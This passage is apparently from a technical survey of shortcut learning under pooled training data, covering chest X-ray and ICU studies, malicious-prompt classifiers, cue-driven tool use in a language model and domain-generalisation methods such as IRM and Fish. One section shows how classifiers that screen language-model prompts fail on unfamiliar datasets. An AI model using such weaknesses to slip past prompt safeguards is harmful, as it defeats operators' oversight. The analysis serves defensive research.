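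An accuracy of 16% is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, probably because the disease is rare. If few patients in the training data are sick, a network that gives the more likely answer will seldom answer "sick", so it will miss most of the sick patients. Adding data from a hospital with less disease can make this worse. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC's images but in only 5.1% of the images from MIMIC and the NIH combined. A network trained on the combined set could miss more sick patients just because it answers "sick" less often, even if it doesn't use the hospital as a cue.

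### Which patients gained and which lost

Compton and colleagues tested for the shortcut by checking in which groups of patients the network's accuracy rose and in which it fell. The pneumonia rate in the NIH's images is 1.3%, about a fifth of MIMIC's. A network that relied only on the hospital would therefore label every MIMIC patient sick and every NIH patient healthy, and would be right only about MIMIC's sick patients and the NIH's healthy ones. A network that starts to rely on the hospital should improve on those two groups and get worse on MIMIC's healthy patients and the NIH's sick ones. A network that makes better use of the lungs should not lose accuracy on any group.

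In 37 (79%) of the 47 comparisons that showed harm, accuracy rose on the patients the shortcut gets right and fell on the patients it gets wrong. Reluctance to answer "sick" does not explain this pattern well, because it would help healthy patients and hurt sick ones at both hospitals. Accuracy would then rise for one group and fall for the other within each pair.

The figure of 79% still overstates the evidence somewhat. Compton and colleagues selected these 47 comparisons because worst-group accuracy had fallen, and in 44 of them the worst group was one for which the shortcut gives the wrong prediction. This selection made some loss among those patients likely, so the gains among the other patients are more informative.

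The pattern of harm also suggests that the shortcut was not the only cause. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy suffered more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. A regression on the disease and the ratio of the two rates predicted the changes with a correlation of 0.57. Knowing a patient's hospital is as informative about the disease when the added hospital has five times the original rate as when it has a fifth of it, so a shortcut alone would not obviously do more harm in one case than the other. But adding a hospital with many sick patients also gives the network more examples of the disease. Compton and colleagues note that this benefit can outweigh a shortcut, so an improvement in worst-group accuracy does not prove that the network ignored the hospital.

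### Recognising the source of an image

The disease networks had the information they needed for a shortcut. Compton and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the hospital from the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer. The classifier was almost perfect for every pair of hospitals, including hospitals whose images were not in the network's training data. The same outputs predicted the disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

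They also trained networks to recognise the hospital from ever smaller squares cut from the centre of the X-ray. With a square of 8×8 pixels, a network could distinguish images in the MIMIC and CheXpert collections from those in the other two with 99.6% accuracy. Sixty-four pixels show almost no anatomy, so the signal is probably in the fine texture of the image. Naming the exact hospital was harder, with accuracy falling from 99.9% for the full image to 73.0% for the smallest square, compared with 25% for guessing.

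Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the source test on the same four collections. They trained a network to identify which collection an image came from, using only images taken from the same angle, and it was correct for 98.5% of images overall. CheXpert was the hardest to recognise, at 89.7%. Text markers in some of the images may have helped the network.

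However, each of their disease networks was trained on a single collection, so the study did not test pooling. The networks did much worse on the other collections. One type, trained on PadChest, had an AUC of 0.944 on new PadChest images but 0.646 on CheXpert. It may have relied on traces of PadChest's equipment, but the patients and labels also changed. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 labels each from MIMIC and CheXpert. Software had extracted most of these labels from written reports. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either collection. One agreed with 35% of CheXpert's pneumonia labels, and the other with 15%.

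Unreliable labels also make the results on pooling harder to interpret. If each hospital uses "pneumonia" to mean something slightly different, a network trained on the recorded labels can predict them better by recognising the hospital, even when the true disease rates are equal.

A classifier can learn shortcuts from the properties of an image file as well as from the picture itself. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of children's chest X-rays, giving it only file properties such as dimensions, size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy children) was 99.2% on files held back from the training data. On the dataset's official test files it was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

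This proves that the training files contain a nearly perfect cue, but image networks might not use it, because they receive the picture and not the file's properties. Vangala and colleagues found that pretrained image networks still distinguished sick from healthy children quite well in the official test set, so the networks must have learned something from the X-rays that the file classifier could not.

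### Balancing the disease rates

Compton and colleagues also tried equalising the disease rates by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease. This can remove much of the data. For example, raising the NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's would require discarding about four-fifths of the NIH's images.

Balancing gave better worst-group accuracy than plain pooling in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had done harm. But the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of the 47, and in the other 14 it would still have been better to leave the second hospital out. Of the 61 comparisons where plain pooling had helped, balancing lowered accuracy in 26, probably because it discarded useful images. When the size of the training set was held fixed, accuracy fell in 16% of tasks instead of 27%.

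Balancing helped most when the hospitals' disease rates were far apart, whichever hospital had the higher rate. This result fits the shortcut explanation better than the effect of adding a hospital did. But discarding healthy patients also makes the disease more common in the training set as a whole, which confounds the test somewhat. In the MIMIC and NIH example, the pneumonia rate would rise from 5.1% to 6.8%, which could make a network more likely to predict pneumonia at both hospitals.

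Balancing disease rates across hospitals can also fail because the hospital, though it no longer predicts the disease by itself, may still help a network interpret the image. Suppose that half of the patients at each of two equally large hospitals are sick. The disease makes an X-ray one step brighter, and so does hospital A's scanner. An image that is two steps brighter must show a sick patient at A, and one with no extra brightness must show a healthy patient at B. An image that is one step brighter could show either a healthy patient at A or a sick patient at B, so the network can classify it correctly only if it can tell which hospital it came from.

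To tell healthy patients at hospital A from sick patients at hospital B, the network has to identify the hospital. If the image's texture always reveals the hospital, the network can classify everyone correctly. If the texture points to the right hospital only 90% of the time, the network misclassifies 10% of the healthy patients at A and 10% of the sick patients at B, and nobody else. It will make more mistakes at a new site where those two kinds of patient are more common. The network depends on recognising the hospital even though the training data were perfectly balanced.

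Compton and colleagues draw on an earlier theoretical result that balancing can fail when the input doesn't fully determine the shortcut feature. Their own data include one suggestive example, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). Balancing failed most often for this label, and the networks trained on it carried the least information about the hospital. A linear classifier identified the hospital from these networks 93% of the time, compared with 99% for networks trained on the other labels.

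### When more data hurts for other reasons

A drop in accuracy after pooling does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained more than 28,000 models of three types to predict deaths in intensive care from patients' records. They used data from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. Adding one hospital's records to the training data raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

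They treat the problem as a trade-off between the amount of data and how closely it resembles the patients of interest. To measure resemblance, they trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more confidently the classifier identified one hospital's patients, the worse a model trained at that hospital tended to do at the other. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.30, but stronger than any they found with differences in age, race, sex or death rate.

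This measure helped them choose which hospitals to add. For one hospital, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data, 0.855 after adding the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 after adding the three least similar. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals did not change it. Adding the three most similar hospitals also lowered accuracy on the worst demographic group from 75.0% to 50.0%, though Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. At another hospital, adding similar data raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 83.3%.

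Their classifier is much like those that recognise the source of an X-ray, but they use it to measure how much the hospitals' data differ, not to look for a cue. They did not test whether the pooled models treated two patients with the same symptoms differently because of the hospital. Their results would make sense even if no model did so, since a model trained on patients from an unusual hospital may simply learn patterns that don't hold for patients elsewhere.

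Adding data from the same source can also fail to improve accuracy. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), another study of intensive care, started with 1,000 patients from a hospital and added patients from a single demographic group. The added patients did not reliably improve accuracy on their group, even when they came from the same hospital. Choosing the source with the most patients from that group did not solve the problem either.

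The mammogram study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues looks like a much clearer case of a shortcut. Its main dataset came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, where only 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious. The two outside datasets supplied only abnormal cases and were easy to recognise, so a model could label their images abnormal from the source alone.

| Training data | AUC on Newfoundland exams | AUC with outside cases added to the test |
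|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | – |
| Plus abnormal cases from CMMD (China) | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| Plus abnormal cases from CBIS-DDSM (scanned film) | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| Plus both | 0.620 | 0.648 |

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases shifted the model towards detecting the source of an image, but the last column is hard to reconcile with that. In those tests, all of the normal exams came from Newfoundland and all of the outside cases were abnormal, so recognising the source should have raised the score substantially. If outside cases made up half of the abnormal ones, a model that used only the source would score 0.75, because it would rank every outside case above every normal exam and do no better than chance on the rest. Outside cases probably made up more than half, since each outside dataset has more than ten times as many abnormal cases as Newfoundland,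 but no pooled model scored above 0.653.

A simpler explanation may be that the outside cases crowded out the local ones. Each batch of 80 training images contained 20 abnormal ones. Before pooling, all 20 came from Newfoundland. Afterwards, most probably came from the outside datasets, whose tumours are often easier to see than the subtle signs found in screening. The model would then have trained far less on the kind of cases in the main test. The study establishes that adding this data did harm and that the source was available as a cue, but not that the cue caused the harm.

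### Classifying prompts from 18 datasets

Companies that run language models often use a second model, a classifier, to detect malicious prompts, which are designed to make the system break its rules. Developers typically train these classifiers on several public datasets at once. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, tested how well they work on a dataset they were not trained on.

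The study combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A language model processed each prompt, and a simple linear classifier used the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to predict whether the prompt was malicious. For the main tests, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For those 11 datasets, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label, as with the outside mammograms. For instance, a collection of old company emails was entirely harmless, so a classifier could learn to treat anything formatted like an email as safe.

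Fomin tested classifiers of malicious prompts in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The other method trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one, repeating this for each dataset. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with a dataset left out, which means the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower when the test dataset was left out of training.

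Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy on the company emails fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, while accuracy on one of the mixed datasets barely changed, from 97.9% to 96.7%. On another dataset, the classifier found 98.9% of the malicious prompts when it used one language model's activations and none when it used another's. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for all four models, so a developer who saw only those scores would have had no warning of these differences.

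Datasets with only one kind of label do not account for the whole gap. Among five datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the classifier had not trained on the dataset it was tested on. Part of the loss comes from using a fixed cut-off to turn scores into decisions. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 for some left-out datasets to 0.73 for another, so the usual value of 0.5 worked poorly for some of them. This variation cannot explain the fall in AUC within a single dataset, because AUC does not depend on a cut-off, but it can lower an AUC calculated from the pooled predictions for all the datasets.

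A new dataset may also contain kinds of prompts that the others lack, and a classifier could do badly on these even if it had learned no shortcuts. When Fomin left out whole categories of prompts rather than just single datasets, accuracy on one category fell further, from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Seven fixes and a caveat

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in overall performance on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

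| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier so that a second one cannot recover the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of prompts | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
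| Removing features identified as shortcuts (with the language model Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to solving the problem, although the changes appear to be in accuracy and the original gap is in AUC, so they are not directly comparable. The first remedy also gave unstable results, and Fomin does not rule out that better settings exist.

The second remedy, removing the directions that reveal the dataset, lowered performance by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that reveal the dataset must also contain information about whether a prompt is malicious. The effects on individual datasets were much larger and went both ways, with a gain of 21.4 points on one and a loss of 34.4 on another.

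To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A linear classifier could name a prompt's dataset from these features 96.6% of the time. For each feature j, Fomin compared the classifier's weight after training on all of the datasets, wⱼ, with its weight after leaving out dataset i, and took the lowest ratio:

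retention of feature j = minimum over i of (weight without dataset i) / wⱼ

Retention is near 1 when a feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out, and low when its importance depends on one particular dataset. If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.1 when the emails are left out, its retention is at most 0.05, and it was probably a sign of the emails rather than of harmlessness in general. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts, but the count would be 7 with a threshold of 0.3 and 28 with a threshold of 0.7.

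But removing all 14 features barely changed the AUC on left-out data, which went from 0.867 to 0.866 averaged over the mixed datasets. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information and take over, and explicitly declines to claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. That caution seems right, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and removing 14 of them hardly tests whether the classifier needs to recognise the dataset. The result does show that listing suspicious features doesn't explain a model's failures.

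### A formatting cue and the choice of tool

Pooling can also affect what a language model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, to use web search and a program that runs Python code. The training data contained 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematical ones, for which code is useful. The model received a reward if its final answer was correct.

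In one experiment, every factual question included a sentence telling the model to put its final answer between two tags. The mathematical questions did not. The sentence is therefore a between-domain cue that perfectly predicts the right tool in the combined data. It is also unnecessary as a cue, because anyone can tell a factual question from a mathematical one by reading it.

After training, Yang and colleagues gave the model new mathematical questions with and without the sentence. The table shows how often it searched the web.

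| Training | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| On questions without the cue | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| On factual questions with the cue | 1.7% | 23.4% |

The sentence had almost no effect on a model that had not trained with it, so its wording alone doesn't explain the result. The model trained with it still did not search on more than three-quarters of the questions, so the sentence did not fully determine the choice of tool. Another cue, a made-up label resembling a web index entry, had a larger effect on a set of easier math questions, raising the share of questions on which the model searched from 0.9% to 40.1%.

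Someone who checked only the answers would miss many of these searches, because the model can ignore the search results and still solve the problem. When the formatting sentence was present, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 48.8% in the model trained with the cue, but it also fell from 56.4% to 51.2% in the model trained without it, so most of the loss seems to come from the formatting instruction itself.

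The shortcut did not appear when Yang and colleagues instead added cues that suggested programming to the mathematical questions, and the model did not start running much more code on factual ones. They suggest that the model may never have learned a strong habit of using code for a cue to trigger, because its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

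The meaning of the cue mattered too. A programming cue marked the factual questions as reliably as the formatting sentence had, but it raised the share of mathematical questions on which the model searched by at most 3.5 percentage points. A cue evidently has to be easy for the model to associate with searching, as well as identify the domain. The formatting sentence was presumably easier to associate because the model's earlier training had already connected certain formats with searching.

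Yang and colleagues then weakened the link by varying what share of the training questions with the sentence called for a search. When all of them did, the sentence raised the search rate by 21.7 points. When 90% or 80% did, the increase was about 12 points, and at 70% it was zero. They trained only one model for each setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Penalising the model for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary removed the effect.

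### Evidence of a shortcut and evidence of harm

These studies differ in whether anyone changed the suspected cue, or its link to the label, and then looked at what the model did.

| Study | Result | Test of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Better scores at the training hospitals but not elsewhere | Changed the difference in disease rates |
| Compton and colleagues | Lower worst-group accuracy in 43% of comparisons | Compared groups and balanced the disease rates |
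| Shen and colleagues | Gains at some hospitals, losses at others | None |
| Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues | Lower AUC with each added source | Showed that the source was recognisable |
| Rafferty and Rajan | Poor transfer, without pooling | Showed that the source was recognisable |
| Fomin | Lower AUC on unseen datasets | Removed suspected features, with almost no effect |
| Yang and colleagues | Unnecessary searches | Added the cue to otherwise identical questions |

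The tool-use experiment gives the most direct evidence, since an irrelevant sentence changed the model's behaviour on the same question. But Yang and colleagues planted that sentence and made the link perfect, so their result doesn't indicate how often such cues arise by accident. In the X-ray studies, nobody planted the cues. Zech and colleagues' subsamples show that a difference in disease rates can produce a shortcut. The gains and losses that Compton and colleagues found make it likely that this happened in many ordinary combinations of hospitals, though probably alongside other effects.

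The evidence on prompts falls in between. Classifiers clearly do worse on unfamiliar datasets, and the datasets are easy to recognise, but unfamiliar content could explain some of the drop. One way to test this would be to rewrite the same prompt in the formats of several datasets and see whether the classifier's answer changes. The equivalent for X-rays would be to give one patient's image the texture of another hospital's scanner while leaving the lungs unchanged.

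## Training methods that compare domains

Averaging the domains' gradients discards information about how they differ. Several training methods use that information to suppress whatever varies across domains, on the theory that a core feature should look the same in all of them. These methods rest on different assumptions about what stays the same, so they can suppress different cues.

In case 1 of the two-weight example, the core feature agrees with the label in 75% of the pictures in both domains. The background agrees with the label in 95% of pictures in domain A and 75% in domain B. The table shows the results of applying the tests behind four of the methods to each feature on its own.

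| Method | What it compares | Core feature in A and B | Background in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-mask | Sign of the first gradient | negative, negative | negative, negative |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Best weight | 1.10, 1.10 | 2.94, 1.10 |
| V-REx | Loss after pooled training | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | How often the feature is +1 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

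A method can reject the background as a cue only if the quantity it compares differs between the two domains. In this case, IRM and V-REx can detect the cue, but the AND-mask and DANN can't.

### The AND-mask

The AND-mask, from Parascandolo and colleagues, changes the training step. It calculates each domain's gradient separately and looks at the signs for each weight. If too few domains agree on the sign, the weight gets no update. With d domains and a threshold τ between 0 and 1, weight j moves only if

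|Σₑ sign(∇Lₑ)ⱼ| ≥ τd

where a sign is +1, −1 or, for a gradient of exactly zero, 0. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary training, and a threshold of 1 requires every domain to agree. With ten domains and τ = 0.6, the signs must add up to at least 6 in either direction, so at least eight domains must agree if none of the gradients is zero.

Weights that pass get the ordinary average gradient. The geometric mean would be closer to a logical AND, but it is undefined when signs differ. Common optimisers also rescale each weight's gradient, so the gradient's exact size matters less than whether it is zero.

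In case 2, the background agrees with the label 40% of the time in B. The first gradients for the background's weight are −0.45 and +0.10, and the mask blocks the update because their signs differ. The signs stay opposite as long as the weight is zero, so the weight never changes. The core feature's weight reaches 1.10 as usual. Ordinary training would have given the background a weight of 0.73.

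In case 1, both gradients on the background are negative, so the mask doesn't block them until the weight has grown past the value that suits B. With small steps, training ends with a weight of about 1.05 on the background and 0.82 on the core feature, compared with 1.73 and 1.10 without the mask. Both weights are smaller because the domains' gradients on the core feature also come to have opposite signs. The background still has the larger weight, so it determines every answer, and accuracy in the new domain is still 5%.

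The mask works best on cues whose gradients point in unrelated directions in different domains. If a weight's gradient has a random sign in each of ten domains and all ten signs must agree, the weight passes the mask in only one of 512 steps on average. Parascandolo and colleagues proved that for purely random gradients, the expected squared size of the masked step shrinks exponentially with the number of domains, d. For the ordinary average, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/d.

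Their spirals-and-blobs dataset has cues of this kind. With 32 domains, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, outperforming methods that included IRM and DANN. Ordinary training needed 1,024 domains to learn the spirals. The AND-mask was most reliable with a penalty on large weights, which suppresses neurons that happen to respond to the blobs before training starts.

In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 16 domains and got a more complicated result. They chose each method's settings once with held-out data from the training domains and once with held-out data from the test domain.

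| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

Ordinary training can evidently learn the spirals with the right settings, but data from the training domains doesn't show which settings work, because a model can get perfect accuracy there from the blobs alone. The AND-mask's main advantage in this test is that it depends much less on the choice of settings.

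### Random labels on CIFAR-10

Parascandolo and colleagues also tried the mask on CIFAR-10, which has no domain labels. Its training set contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The researchers treated each picture in a batch of 80 as its own domain and replaced the class labels with random ones, which a network could fit only by memorising individual pictures. An ordinary network memorised the labels, but raising the mask's threshold slightly above zero quickly prevented this. Networks trained with the mask on the true labels still learned and generalised.

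In another test, they randomised only 25% of the labels and used a threshold of 0.2. In a batch of 80, at least 48 pictures must then agree on a weight's sign. Random signs would pass about 9% of the time, so the mask removes most of the noise while still allowing up to 32 pictures to disagree. The masked network scored below chance on the wrongly labelled pictures because it usually gave their true class. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell.

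These results show that the mask hinders memorisation. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a cue such as grass helps with most pictures of cows, unlike a memorised picture, which helps with only one example. With a threshold of 0.2, a cue that appears in most pictures would easily pass the mask.

### Dead zones and the SAND-mask

A mask can also block learning that would have helped. If all d domains must agree, only two of the 2ᵈ possible sign patterns let a weight move, which is 2 out of 32 for five domains. Shahtalebi and colleagues call the regions where no weight moves *dead zones*. Training can still cross them through momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the direction of its earlier steps. When they turned momentum off, the AND-mask failed on the spirals. They also found the mask sensitive to noise and to the random starting weights, partly because a tiny gradient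 counts as much as a large one, so a small disturbance can flip a sign and block the update.

Their SAND-mask replaces the yes-or-no decision with a multiplier between 0 and 1:

m = max(0, tanh((|average sign| − τ) / σ²))

Here σ² is the variance of the domains' gradients on that weight, divided by the square of their average. The multiplier is close to 1 when the gradients agree in both sign and size, and it shrinks as their sizes diverge.

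In case 1, the background's first gradients have the same sign but different sizes, so the SAND-mask shrinks the first step on the background. With τ = 0.9, it multiplies that step by about 0.84 and leaves the step on the core feature unchanged. This only slows the learning of the background. On the spirals, the SAND-mask did much worse than the AND-mask it was meant to improve (see the table above), and Shahtalebi and colleagues could not explain why.

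They also point out a problem with both masks, which change the training steps but not the loss. If the core feature is imperfect, a network that has learned only that feature still has a substantial loss, so training keeps pushing it towards anything that would lower the loss, including cues.

### Fish and inner products

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, change the objective instead. The inner product of two gradients multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if a step that helps one domain also helps the other. With two domains, their objective is

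L(w) − γ ∇L_A(w) · ∇L_B(w)

where γ sets the strength of the second term. Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive, so they designed a cheaper algorithm called Fish. It copies the weights and takes one step on the copy for each domain in turn, in random order. It then moves the real weights part of the way towards the copy. Each domain's gradient is measured where the previous domain's step ended, and averaged over the possible orders, this adds a small push towards a larger inner product.

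The term slows learning in general, because gradients and their inner product shrink as a model learns. Whether it helps depends on which feature it slows more. With γ = 1 in case 2, the first step on the core feature is 59% of its ordinary size and the first step on the background is 38%, so the term favours the core feature. In case 1, the first step is 28% of its ordinary size on the core feature and 38% on the background. The term favours the background here because both domains push the background's weight strongly in the same direction.

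In Shi and colleagues' own examples, cues don't carry over between domains. One linear example has a core feature that alone is right 93% of the time in every domain, and each domain also has its own cue that is right 97% of the time there. Ordinary training was 57% accurate in a new domain, and Fish was 93% accurate. Fish still gave each training domain's cue half as much weight as the core feature, whereas ordinary training gave each cue more weight than the core feature.

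Shi and colleagues also trained networks to tell squares from ovals in up to 50 domains, each with its own pair of colours. With ten domains, Fish scored 100% on test pictures with shuffled colours, while ordinary training scored 50%, no better than guessing. Fish also scored 50% when they grouped the pictures at random instead of by domain, so its advantage depended on the domain labels. Ordinary training reached 95% only with 40 or more domains. On camera-trap pictures from 324 sites, however, Fish did worse than ordinary training, and Shi and colleagues suspect there were too many domains for it.

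Findings conflict on whether Fish reliably aligns gradients. Shi and colleagues saw the inner product rise during training on the squares and ovals. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that on Colored MNIST and PACS, the angles between Fish's gradient and each domain's gradient fluctuated considerably. It also found that the domains' gradients were less correlated under Fish than in ordinary training.

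### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM, the method Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the cows and camels, looks at where each domain would like the weights to end up. It splits the model into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier on top. The representation must allow one classifier to be the best possible for every domain at once:

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(classifier on representation), such that the classifier is optimal in every domain e

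In case 1, a representation that keeps only the core feature meets this condition because its best weight is 1.10 in both domains. Keeping only the background fails because the best weight differs between domains (2.94 in A and 1.10 in B), and keeping both features fails for the same reason. A representation that discards everything also meets the condition, which is why the objective includes the loss.

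Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regression problem. They draw a number X₁, add noise to get Y, and add more noise to Y to get X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ and the first noise each have variance 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, while the noise added to Y has variance 1 in both. X₂ therefore predicts Y better than X₁ does in both domains, but X₂ is a consequence of Y and could change without Y changing. The best weight on X₁ alone is 1 in both domains, while the best weight on X₂ alone is 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second.

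Solving the full problem would mean training a new classifier for every domain at each step, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a penalty called IRMv1. Multiply all the model's scores f by a number a. If a = 1 is the best multiplier in every domain, the derivative of each domain's loss with respect to a is zero there. The objective is

Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ (dLₑ(a f)/da at a = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After pooled training in case 1, the derivative is −0.12 in A, where larger scores would help, and +0.12 in B, where smaller ones would. With the core feature alone, it is zero in both.

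A model can pass this test while still using a cue, because rescaling the scores is only one way to improve a classifier. Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can then do worse in a new domain than ordinary training. In their second example, the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other.

With half the squared error as the loss, a weight of 0.8 on the core feature alone gives a penalty of zero and a loss of 0.18. A weight of 0.625 on the core feature and 0.33 on the colour also gives a penalty of zero, but with a lower average training loss of 0.16. The second solution therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective however large λ is. In a domain where the colour agrees with the label 20% of the time, that solution has a loss of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for the core feature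 alone. Full IRM would rule it out, because adjusting the colour's weight separately in each domain would still reduce the loss there.

In this example, the misleading solution exists only if the core feature predicts the label correctly more than about 85% of the time. In Colored MNIST, the most common test of IRM, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so the test happens to avoid the problem.

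### V-REx and Fishr

V-REx compares how well the model does in each domain. With two domains, it adds a penalty on the squared difference between their losses:

L(w) + β (L_A(w) − L_B(w))²

In case 1 the domains differ only in how often the background agrees with the label, so their losses are equal only if the background's weight is zero. The core feature alone has a loss of 0.56 in both domains. Pooled training has a lower average loss, 0.35, but its losses are unequal, at 0.22 in domain A and 0.49 in domain B. The penalty on this difference must be strong to outweigh the lower average, and β must exceed about 2.8 even for the core feature alone to have a lower penalized loss than the pooled solution.

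V-REx fails when the core feature is harder to use in one domain than in another, for example because one hospital's images are blurrier. In the regression problem above, predicting Y from X₁ gives a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while using X₂ as the prediction gives 1 in both. V-REx would therefore penalise the correct rule but not the one that uses the cue.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, arrived at a similar condition from the gradients. Fish and the AND-mask average the gradients within each domain and so lose sight of how much individual examples disagree. Fishr calculates the variance of the examples' gradients for each weight. If vₑ is the list of variances for domain e and v is the average over the d domains, the penalty is

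(λ/d) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v‖²

which is the squared distance between each domain's variances and the average, itself averaged over the domains.

The two-weight model shows why this resembles V-REx. An example's squared gradient on either weight equals the squared probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so its average over a domain is the model's mean squared error there. After pooled training in case 1, that error is 0.06 in A and 0.16 in B, whereas using the core feature alone gives 0.19 in both. The gradient variance is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient, but Ramé and colleagues found that this subtraction made little practical difference. They also showed that the variances closely track the curvature of each domain's loss, so matching them should reduce the inconsistency that Parascandolo and colleagues defined.

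Ramé and colleagues compared these methods on Colored MNIST with its two original training domains.

| Method | Training images | Colours reversed | Grey test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |

The last column shows that, with the colour removed, the ordinary network recognised digits as well as any of the others. It had learned the shapes, but colour outweighed them in its predictions, much as it does in the two-weight model in case 1. The penalties removed the colour's influence without improving how well the network recognised shapes.

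All three methods used a training schedule tuned for IRM, in which the penalty stays weak for 190 passes through the data and then jumps. The network first learns useful features through ordinary training, and the penalty then selects among them. The penalty would have had little to select from if the network had not already learned the shapes.

### How many domains are enough?

Case 1 needs only two domains because it has only one cue. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear models, a solution that satisfies IRM in sufficiently varied training domains also satisfies it in all others, a result that *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) restates. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many domains this takes for a simple classification problem, in which core features relate to the label the same way in every domain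 and cues relate to it differently between domains. If the cues have k dimensions and the model is linear, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only core features when there are more than k domains. With k or fewer, its solution relies on cues, even with unlimited data from each domain.

The reason is that changes in the parts of a cue can cancel out when the parts are combined. Suppose a cue consists of two numbers. For one class, they are typically 2 and 1 in domain A and 1 and 2 in domain B. For the other class, the signs are reversed. The noise is the same everywhere. Each number's best weight differs between the domains, but the sum is typically 3 for the first class and −3 for the second in both domains, so its best weight is the same. IRM would treat the sum as a core feature. In a third domain where the numbers are typically −2 and −1 for the first class and the reverse for the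 second, a model that relied on the sum would usually be wrong.

Adding a training domain with values such as 1 and −1 would rule out the sum. Each new domain adds one equation that a combination of cues must satisfy, and each dimension of the cue adds one unknown. In general, some combination satisfies all the equations until there are more domains than dimensions.

The blobs dataset from Parascandolo and colleagues has 32 dimensions and 32 training domains, so a combination of this kind almost certainly exists. In their two-domain illustration, the combination is the diagonal rule, which adds the two coordinates and works equally well in both domains. The existence of such a combination probably helps explain why IRM did not solve the dataset.

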